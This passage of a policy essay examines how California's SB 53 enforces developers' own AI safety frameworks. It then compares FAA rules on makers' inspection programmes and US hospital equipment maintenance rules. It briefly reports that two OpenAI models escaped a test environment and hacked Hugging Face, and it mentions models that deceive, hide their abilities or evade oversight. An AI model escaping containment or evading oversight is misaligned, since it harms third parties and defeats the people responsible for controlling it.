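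Government enforcement of a developer's own safety framework reverses the central case, because the public body is a regulator and the text binds only its author. It avoids the problem the Supreme Court saw in *Carter Coal*, since one developer's framework does not bind its competitors. But the developer still decides most of the rule's content and can rewrite the rule later.

### What SB 53 requires

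The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must write a framework.

The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A system that wrongly denied benefits to thousands of people would fall outside the definition.

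Each framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
- reducing the risks that the tests reveal;
- reviewing this work before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- using outside assessors;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft and tampering;
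- responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure staff carry all this out;
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight.

The word "approaches" gives companies a lot of discretion. A developer must explain how it sets its thresholds, but it can set them high. It must explain how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't specify how often assessors should test or what access they need.

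With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how outsiders took part in them. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the public records act. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. This protection matters because hardly anyone else could tell whether a company was following its framework.

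A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company required to write a framework, although penalties for several violations could add up. Only the Attorney General can bring a case.

SB 53 bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how these developers manage catastrophic risk, though they could probably still put conditions in their purchase contracts. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If a Pentagon contract required a developer to switch off a safeguard it had promised in its framework, California probably couldn't enforce the promise.

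### How a developer changes its framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval and doesn't have to announce the change in advance.

SB 53 therefore works like a dynamic reference to each company's framework. California's officials cannot reject a revised framework, even if it is plainly weaker, whereas the consumer safety regulator can reject a revision of ASTM's toy standard.

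The law sets stricter conditions for using outside text in incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal law or guidance document instead of California's reporting rules if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. The office must withdraw its permission if the federal standard no longer meets that test.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

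Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stronger ones for more dangerous models. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind. The promise to pause didn't depend on what competitors did.

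Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" but loosened some of the rules around it. Anthropic (2026) reports in its online history of the policy that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. This explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed the missed deadline itself. If SB 53 had been in force, the late tests might have violated it, but extending the interval would have been lawful.

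In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard for the company's next safety level. Anthropic reasoned that the risks were more likely to come from users bypassing a model's safeguards than from employees stealing the model. Anthropic first applied the standard to a model eight days after the change.

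The promise to pause ended with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, nearly two months after SB 53 took effect. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the stronger recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over competitors, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, but neither condition is met when a reckless competitor is close behind.

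SB 53 would not have prevented this change. It required Anthropic to publish the new text and a justification, and the company published both on the day the policy took effect (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's own procedure is stricter than the law's, since the company promises to publish each revision by its effective date and to log what changed.

Anthropic gave a serious reason for the change. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. But a law that only requires companies to keep the promises they choose to make doesn't solve the competitive problem, because a competitor can still promise less.

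OpenAI had made a similar change before SB 53 existed, when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium risk", but after the revision might release one with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar model.

A company that removes a promise to pause can still choose to pause. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified that the company could do so whenever it thought this appropriate. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company suspended the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. SB 53 gives California no power to keep that pause in place if Anthropic decides to end it.

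### Which document the law enforces

The Responsible Scaling Policy may not be the document that California enforces. Anthropic calls it a voluntary framework and says it deals with SB 53's requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU's code of practice. The company's Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its safety work and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

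Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the risks it considers most important. Still, having two documents lets a company make ambitious promises in one and legally enforceable promises in the other. The Attorney General could argue that the voluntary document counts too, because the law defines a framework broadly as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. The company would reply that it wrote the other document to comply with the law.

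The ban on false statements is harder to avoid. It covers any materially false or misleading statement a developer makes, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore break the law.

### The first disputes

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities, and alleged that OpenAI had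 released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

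OpenAI may have been right about the model, but it had written the rule, interpreted it when the product was ready and judged whether the product met the condition. A court could reject OpenAI's interpretation. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not a failure to follow the framework. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. The gap exists partly because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and most other harm has to reach the catastrophic threshold. A serious break-in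 that injures nobody can meet neither condition.

In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the summer's hacks. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also mentions allegedly deceptive safety claims. A court has yet to rule on these allegations. Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53, and a public nuisance claim doesn't depend on what a company promised in its framework.

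CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even an Attorney General with subpoena power struggled to find out what had happened inside OpenAI. Checking whether a company has kept the less visible promises in its safety framework could be harder still.

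### New York and the EU code of practice

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a less strict version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the later version "closely tracks" California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the changes cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike earlier drafts, the final law does not require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

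New York does have an advantage in the regulator it is creating. The new state office will have authority to make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might use that authority to demand more detailed frameworks, which would give officials some of the companies' control over the content. Illinois has also passed a law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

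The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it with comments from developers, researchers and campaign groups, so it is closer to a consensus standard than to a company's own policy. Its safety and security chapter covers models that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. A developer that signs the chapter must write a framework, set the level of risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must give the European Commission's AI Office the framework and each update within five business days, largely without redactions. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing it would help assess or reduce the risks.

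| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same revenue threshold | Developers of systemic-risk models that sign the chapter |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
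| Who enforces it | Attorney General | New state office and Attorney General | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Act's duties since August 2025, Commission's power to fine since August 2026 |

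The EU might have been able to challenge a change like Anthropic's. The AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever they promise in their frameworks. If a developer weakened its framework too far, the Commission could argue that the developer no longer met that duty. The Commission would still have to show that the new safeguards were inadequate, and the developer holds most of the technical knowledge needed to do that.

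### Why let developers write the rules?

That shortage of knowledge is the main argument for SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers, describes the law as letting developers design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. The writers argue that rules made too early could lock in methods that don't work, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules.

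Anthropic's revisions support this argument. The company has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI that automates AI research, including in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the people who build the models can't settle on a definition, a legislature that had written one into a statute in 2023 would probably have got it wrong. The revisions also show how hard it would be for an outsider to prove that a company had crossed its own threshold.

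Publication also lets outsiders compare companies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have reached 52 per cent. Few frameworks set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specified when the company would stop development. The study graded only documents, so a company with good practices but a framework that lacks detail would score badly, and the results predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. A regulator could still use this kind of comparison to ask one developer why it doesn't do what another already does.

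A duty to keep promises may also discourage companies from making them. A developer that writes "we will test every model with outside experts" risks a penalty that a competitor with vaguer commitments avoids. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The defence of this approach therefore depends on whether, after the first few years, legislatures use the published evidence to set minimum requirements.

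Experts move between government and industry, which complicates this. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports. The report discloses all these moves, and they don't show that anyone biased the advice. So few people understand the subject that a state would struggle to find advisers whom developers might never want to hire.

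### Federal promises and unpublished tests

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) and give oversight staff enough power to stop the models from hacking other systems. Outside assessors are to evaluate the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review reports on the controls.

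The commitment to independent audits goes further than SB 53, which only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. But the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitment, and President Trump called it "morally binding". California's ban on false statements might give it some unintended legal force, because the Attorney General could arguably sue a signatory that falsely claimed to have completed an audit of its catastrophic-risk controls.

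The government also tests advanced models before their release, under a process that grew out of a June 2026 executive order. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many of the process's details were confidential. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

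Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could show people what to ask for. That reason doesn't obviously apply to who runs the tests, what counts as passing or what happens to a model that fails. Mendelson objected that people had to pay to read pipeline standards, but here they can't read the standard at all. Participation is officially voluntary, but if a developer delays or changes a model because of the results, the tests affect everyone who uses it.

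### Industry's influence on the next laws

Developers published safety frameworks before laws required them. The findings in California's SB 53 describe publishing a framework as an established industry practice, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Companies also lobbied on SB 53 directly, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying weakened the bill. California's governor had already vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047.

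OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and then, in August 2026, asked California to strengthen it. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter security requirements. The July hack had exposed this weakness. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but said the rules might be necessary anyway. SB 53's revenue threshold would limit the effect on start-ups if California kept it for the new duties.

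Anthropic drafted a federal bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress. Politico published the text in October 2026. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

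The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, which recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. A company may reasonably propose a bill it thinks can pass, and Congress would still have to vote on it. But most critics could not comment on the draft until somebody leaked it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation, which gave critics something to respond to before the next bill was written.

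## Aircraft makers' manuals and the US aviation regulator

Operators of business jets and twin-engine turboprops under the general US flight rules must have them inspected under a set programme, and may choose the one the manufacturer wrote. The regulation, § 91.409(f)(3), calls this "a current inspection program recommended by the manufacturer". The industry long took "current" to mean the newest version. In 2008, lawyers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, rejected that reading and decided that operators were not required to follow every revision.

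This case involves no AI, but it is closer to a county adopting OpenAI's usage policy than the toy and pipeline standards are, because a single company writes the text about its own product. One difference is that the regulator sees the text early, when it certifies a design. According to the FAA's *Inspection Programs for Single-Engine Turbine-Powered Airplanes and Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), makers must then submit their maintenance instructions, including inspection intervals, for the agency's acceptance.

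### What "current" means

The question mattered to owners of the Cessna 425 and 441 Conquest, two ageing turboprops. Cessna had updated the inspection programme for these aircraft several times, and owners faced having the wings taken off for inspection. *Turbine owners get more say in aircraft maintenance*, written for AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, puts the cost of the most intrusive inspections at more than $250,000 and the time on the ground at 12 weeks.

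In August 2008 the FAA's maintenance division asked the agency's lawyers whether an operator must comply when a manufacturer amends its programme. The division noted that the answer had historically been yes, but the lawyers disagreed in the FAA's *Legal Interpretation of 14 C.F.R. § 91.409(f)(3)* (2008), dated 5 December. They reasoned that if "current" in the regulation meant an ongoing duty, a manufacturer could change owners' legal obligations by reissuing a manual, and would in effect be making rules. The FAA cannot delegate its rule-making power to manufacturers. Federal law also normally requires public notice and a chance to comment before a new rule binds anyone, and a manufacturer offers neither when it revises a manual. The lawyers found nothing in the regulation's history to suggest that the agency had wanted future revisions to bind owners automatically.

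A programme therefore has to be current only on the day the operator adopts it, and it remains valid for that operator until the FAA itself orders a change. The lawyers also argued that revisions written with new models in mind could unfairly burden owners of older aircraft with costs they "did not bargain for".

This makes § 91.409(f)(3) a static reference with a different date for each operator. Two identical aircraft can lawfully be maintained under different versions of the maker's programme. The FAA told a Texas maintenance firm in 2010 that a new owner cannot reuse the original programme if the maker has since changed it, so a sale can bring an aircraft up to date.

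### Objections from repair stations

Trautvetter reported in *ARSA to FAA* that the interpretation drew "widespread criticism". The Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA), which represents maintenance firms, complained of confusion and asked in *When Current Is Past* which programme a mechanic should use if the owner had never clearly chosen one. The FAA answered in May 2009 that an operator must properly adopt a programme while it is current. An owner who had never chosen a programme presumably couldn't go back to a cheaper, older one.

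A more serious worry is that owners will skip inspections that would have found a dangerous fault. Makers revise programmes partly because they learn how aircraft age. Even AOPA, which welcomed the interpretation, pointed out that the maker had learned a lot about the Conquests over 20 to 30 years. An owner facing a $250,000 bill has a reason to consider the new inspections unnecessary.

The FAA's lawyers replied that operators may adopt revisions voluntarily and typically do, and that the agency can order a change when safety requires it. In *FAA clarifies its meaning of 'current'* (Wood, 2009), an official of the National Business Aviation Association agreed that most operators follow an "ever-evolving program", and added that doing so protects an aircraft's value and the operator's insurability. This argument is reasonable for business jets, whose buyers and insurers care about maintenance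 records. It is weaker for a town that ignores a chatbot vendor's new warning, because a town rarely has a buyer checking its work. Neither side seems to have produced figures on how many aircraft owners skip revisions.

Keeping an old version also caused practical problems. Steven Tommer, an inspector at a maintenance company in Cleveland, described owners who arrived without a copy of the programme they had adopted years before and could get only the newest one from the maker. FAA lawyers told him in *Request for Legal Interpretation of the Phrase "Current Manufacturer's Maintenance Manual"* that if he couldn't find the adopted programme, he couldn't perform that inspection. The Texas firm had a related problem with the Cessna 441, because Cessna had changed both the programme and the maintenance manuals so much that the old programme no longer worked with the new manuals. The FAA's *Request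 for Legal Interpretation on Maintenance Manual/Instructions* (2010) allowed mechanics to use the matching old manuals unless the agency had reason to find them unacceptable.

### The same word in other rules

The FAA's lawyers spent the next decade explaining that the effect of a revision depends on the rule in question:

| Subject of the rule | Effect of a maker's later revision |
|---|---|
| Inspection programme an owner has adopted, § 91.409(f)(3) | Does not bind unless the owner adopts it or the FAA orders it |
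| How a mechanic does the work, § 43.13(a) | The newest manual is the "current" one, but the mechanic may use other methods the FAA finds acceptable |
| Airworthiness limitations, § 43.16 | The approved limits bind, and the maker cannot change them alone |
| Engines and propellers on small charter aircraft, § 135.421 | Depends on how the operator worded its adoption |

Under § 43.13(a), the FAA has the burden of proof. Averman (2010) explains in *Legal Interpretation of "Current" as it Applies to Maintenance Manuals* that if a mechanic works from an older manual, the agency must show why that was unacceptable before it can prove a violation. However, the FAA's *Request for Legal Interpretation on the Use of Manufacturers' Publications* (2011) states that a mechanic may not ignore the manual and do nothing, and that the work must leave the aircraft at least equal to its original or properly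 altered condition.

The airworthiness limitations section of a maker's instructions sets compulsory replacement times and structural inspections. The FAA approves this section separately, and the maker must clearly mark it off from the rest. A revision binds an existing aircraft only if it is part of that aircraft's approved programme or the FAA orders it. In 2017 Harvey Cash of South Carolina asked whether an engine maker had overstepped its authority by moving material from its optional bulletins into a new manual. The FAA replied in *Applicability of 14 C.F.R. Part 43 Maintenance Regulations* (2017) that a maker may add to its instructions as long as it doesn't amend the approved limitations on its own, but that the additions don't become compulsory just because they are in the manual.

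The rule for small charter aircraft comes closest to the choice facing a county. Peter and Averman (2017), in *Response to Request for Interpretation of 14 C.F.R. § 135.421(b)*, considered two operators. One adopts the maker's maintenance programme as of a specific date and need not follow later bulletins unless the programme includes them. The other promises to follow the maker's "current" programme without giving a date, so it must follow every later maintenance bulletin. It can end this obligation by adopting the version in force on the day it decides to stop, or by getting the FAA to approve a programme of its own.

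"Current" without a date therefore refers to a fixed version when the FAA uses it in § 91.409(f)(3), but includes future versions when an operator uses it in a promise about its own conduct. The FAA's lawyers can defend this difference because an operator consents to its own promise and can withdraw from it, whereas a regulation binds everyone it covers. The Oregon sheriff's order to keep up with changes to a chatbot's terms resembles the operator's undated promise, except that deputies did not choose the order and cannot withdraw from it.

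The FAA has sometimes made makers' future documents part of its own requirements. Some of its exemptions for commercial drones require operators to comply with "all manufacturers' safety bulletins", with no cutoff date. Operators apply for these exemptions, so the condition is perhaps closer to a contract than to a general rule. Still, a drone maker can add to an operator's legal duties by issuing a bulletin.

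### How the FAA makes a revision compulsory

When a revision matters for safety, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. It issued one in July 2026 for some of Textron Aviation's King Air B300 turboprops. Textron had told the agency that its manual gave the wrong wing inspection intervals for aircraft with a maximum take-off weight of 16,500 pounds. Cracks could go unnoticed until a wing separated in flight.

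Textron had already revised its manual and sent owners a "Mandatory Service Letter". That label has no legal effect by itself, as Peter and Averman had explained about engine bulletins. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Textron Aviation Inc. Airplanes* (2026) made the new limits compulsory for 113 aircraft registered in the United States. It incorporated the version of the letter dated 27 March 2025, so Textron cannot change the directive by revising the letter. Owners may ask the FAA to approve another way of complying.

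The agency skipped the usual comment period because some aircraft had already passed the new inspection limits. It still invited comments until 8 September and said it might amend the directive in response. The letter is free to read in the online docket. The FAA refers readers to Textron for the inspection manuals that the directive also mentions.

The FAA published the directive almost 16 months after the date on Textron's letter. In the meantime, many owners probably had no legal duty to use the corrected intervals. This gap is a drawback of not letting a maker's revisions bind owners automatically.

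The FAA seeks public comment before making less urgent changes. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Proposes Tighter Falcon 7X Airworthiness Limits for 161 US Jets*, describes a proposal to give operators of two Falcon business jet models 90 days to adopt the fifteenth revision of the maker's airworthiness limits. The public can comment until 21 December.

### Paying for manuals

Repair stations have had a separate duty to keep up-to-date manuals on hand, even when they could lawfully work from older ones. They depend on the makers for updates. The FAA's *Legal Interpretation of the Term "Current"* (2017) acknowledged that some makers refused to supply them, which made compliance impossible. ARSA complained that the agency enforced the repair stations' duty to have the manuals but not the makers' duty to provide them.

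A rule published on 10 November 2026 ends the duty on 11 January 2027. ARSA's *Final Rule Alleviates "Current Data" Burden* traces the change to a petition the association filed in 2019. Repair stations will still need the documents required for the work they do. The FAA's best estimate is that each station will save between $1,000 and $34,159 a year, according to *The FAA Fixed a 1989 Inspection Rule* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed, who writes for investors, points out that small shops were buying manuals from companies that compete with them for repair work.

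The same rule lets owners of single-engine turbine aeroplanes use makers' inspection programmes. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbine Aircraft*, reports that more than 4,500 such aircraft are registered in the United States. Textron petitioned for this change in 2016, and the FAA accepted its argument that makers' programmes suit each model better and require less disassembly. A maker thus helped to write the rule that gives its own text more legal weight. The risk of regulatory capture seems modest, because owners can keep their annual inspections or ask the FAA to approve a programme they write themselves.

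The FAA's 2024 proposal would also write the 2008 interpretation into the regulation. The proposed wording covers the programme that was "the most current program available at the time of selection" and that the owner identified in the maintenance records. The second condition would answer ARSA's old question about which programme to use. The lawyers had recommended clarifying the ambiguous word in 2008, 15 years before the agency proposed a change.

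### A county's version, and a product that changes

A county could adapt the FAA's approach to an AI vendor's set-up guide:

> Staff shall configure the tool according to the vendor's guide of 1 March 2027, or in another way the IT manager has approved in writing. The IT manager may order an urgent change for up to 60 days. The county shall publish the order, and the change lapses unless the commissioners confirm it.

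The clause fixes the version but lets the county act quickly when the vendor reports a security flaw. It also lets staff use a method that works as well as the vendor's, but they need approval first, which makes the clause stricter than § 43.13(a). The FAA has engineers and inspectors who can show afterwards that a mechanic's method was unsafe, but a small county may have nobody who can do the same for an AI tool. The county should also keep its own copy of the guide, or it could end up like Tommer's customers.

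The FAA's approach assumes that the product stays much the same after the sale. When Textron revised its manual, the wings of the aircraft already flying did not change. A company that hosts an AI model can replace it overnight, while the county's adopted guide stays unchanged. If the guide says the tool removes victims' names from police summaries, but after an update in June it starts to miss some, staff could follow both the guide and the county's rule and still publish the names.

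The county could instead approve the guide and a specific model version together, and require a new check whenever the vendor changes the model. But OpenAI's standard agreement doesn't promise notice of every update, so the county might not know when a check is due. Frequent updates could also require more checks than a small office can manage. If the vendor agreed to keep the old version running, that version would fall behind newer ones, like the Pentagon's copy of Claude.

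Textron reported its mistake to the FAA, which could order the owners of all 113 aircraft to act. No American agency seems to have comparable power over the chatbots that local governments use, so a county may learn of a fault only if the vendor discloses it or its own staff notice it.

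## Equipment makers' maintenance schedules in US hospitals

On 2 December 2011 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays hospitals for treating older and poorer Americans, sent state hospital inspectors a memo on how to judge equipment maintenance. It required hospitals to follow the maker's recommendations for much of that work. Engineers who had been adjusting makers' schedules for years protested. In December 2013 CMS gave way on most points and let hospitals depart from the recommendations if they documented their reasons.

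This case doesn't involve AI, but it is probably the closest older parallel to Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, because CMS also made manufacturers' instructions in general binding on the organisations that use their products.

### The 2011 memo

CMS's memo *Clarification of Hospital Equipment Maintenance Requirements* (2011) interpreted a regulation that requires hospitals to maintain equipment "to ensure an acceptable level of safety and quality" but doesn't mention manufacturers. Under the memo, hospitals had to service critical equipment, such as life-support devices and imaging machines, at least as often as the manufacturer recommended. The same applied to new equipment until the hospital had enough maintenance history to justify a change. Hospitals could service other equipment less often if qualified staff documented evidence that this was safe, but they could not replace or omit any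 step the manufacturer recommended. The memo didn't specify an edition of any manual, so manufacturers' revisions would presumably have bound hospitals too. The FAA's lawyers had rejected that result for business jets three years earlier.

Diiulio (2012) traces the memo to a hospital that two accrediting organisations had inspected and only one had passed. No device failure prompted it. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, had let them base maintenance schedules on risk since 1994. Stiefel (2012), in *CMS Maintenance Update Is a Giant Step Backwards*, concedes that CMS's manual already called for following manufacturers' recommendations and that engineers had assumed their own methods were acceptable anyway. CMS apparently thought it was granting some leeway by spelling out when a hospital could change the schedule.

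Enforcement was uneven. CMS let the Joint Commission and another accreditor, DNV, go on inspecting as before. But it also had a random 5 per cent of hospitals inspected directly, and Diiulio reports that those hospitals could be held to the recommendations literally.

### The engineers' evidence

Wang, Baretich and Ritter, three engineers who opposed the memo, cited an estimate that it would cost hospitals between $1 billion and $5 billion a year. But the American Society for Healthcare Engineering (ASHE), which later campaigned against the memo, told hospital facility managers in *CMS Guidance on Maintenance Schedules* (2012) that many hospitals probably complied already.

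The engineers also doubted that makers' schedules deserved so much weight. ECRI Institute's *What happened to evidence-based maintenance?* quotes Ritter, who worked there, as explaining that makers set schedules before production, without field experience, and so tend to be cautious. George Mills, the Joint Commission's director of engineering during the dispute, later gave Brusie the example of two defibrillators. One gets rough use in an ambulance several times a day, while the other sits on a hospital cart and gets a weekly test. A maker that writes one schedule for both will base it on the rougher use in the ambulance.

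In 2012 ASHE and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which publishes standards for medical devices, gave CMS a 244-page packet on how hospitals had adjusted maintenance and what resulted. Hospital engineers also answered a survey about harm from amended schedules. Brusie puts the number surveyed at 2,500 but gives no results. In *Joining forces against the CMS maintenance rule*, Bonner (2012) quotes Mills as saying that nobody had linked an adverse event to the Joint Commission's approach in 17 years.

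Wang and his co-authors analyzed sentinel events, the Joint Commission's term for incidents that seriously harm or kill patients. They estimated that skipped maintenance caused at worst between 0.14 and 0.74 such events in 2011, or no more than 0.6 per billion uses of equipment. They add that a smaller accreditor, the American Osteopathic Association, had required hospitals to follow manufacturers' recommendations for 30 years, and that there was no evidence its hospitals were safer.

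This is decent evidence that the existing system was not causing serious unnoticed harm. It is weaker evidence about any particular schedule, because a failure is counted only if someone notices it, traces it to maintenance and reports it. *An international review of maintenance-related device incidents* (Fischer, 2022) gives a later range of 18 to 172 reported maintenance-related incidents a year in the United States. The range is so wide partly because the FDA, which regulates medical devices, and the Joint Commission report different numbers. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage reporting, and makers tend to blame users. A direct comparison of the two kinds of maintenance would have been more convincing, and in 2012 ECRI was considering doing one with the Joint Commission. CMS had offered no evidence that strict adherence made patients safer.

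### The case for the manufacturer

Imaging and radiation therapy groups wanted CMS to keep the 2011 rule for their machines. Operators can't see radiation, so they rely on calibration to know that a dose is right. A scanner in poor condition may also produce an image that looks normal but hides a tumour. *Room for debate* (Bonner, 2013) quotes Liana Watson of the American Society of Radiologic Technologists, who warned that without proper maintenance, a technologist "could be overexposing the patient".

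This argument also points to a gap in the engineers' figures, which rely on incident reports and so omit overdoses that nobody notices. But it supports careful calibration more than it supports the maker's particular schedule, which an experienced engineer might improve on.

Watson also thought the FDA had approved the makers' recommendations along with their machines. Wang and his co-authors reply that the FDA doesn't require service documents when it approves a device, and examines maintenance instructions only if it audits the maker or sees many incidents. But the FDA's head of medical devices said the agency had shared its concerns about a looser policy with CMS, according to The Gray Sheet's *AAMI Letter Defends And Clarifies Its Standard On Hospital Equipment Maintenance*.

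Two members of Congress who sided with the imaging groups wrote to CMS. Congressional supporters of the strict rule wanted any change to go through formal rulemaking, with public comment. That was a fair request, although CMS had issued the strict rule in a memo that took effect immediately.

### Alternate Equipment Management

CMS replaced the memo on 20 December 2013, again without formal rulemaking. Following the manufacturer's instructions remains the default, but a hospital may now set its own maintenance steps and intervals under an Alternate Equipment Management (AEM) programme. The instructions are therefore one assured way to comply, much the same role that Strauss proposed for workplace caution signs.

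| | 2011 memo | 2013 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing less often than the maker recommends | Non-critical equipment only | Most equipment, after a risk assessment |
| Changing the maker's steps | Not allowed | Allowed on the same terms |
| Critical equipment | Maker's schedule and steps | Eligible for AEM, but inspectors concentrate on it |
| Imaging equipment | Maker's schedule and steps | No change |
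| Medical lasers | Not listed separately | Maker's schedule and steps |
| New equipment without a history | Maker's schedule and steps | No change |

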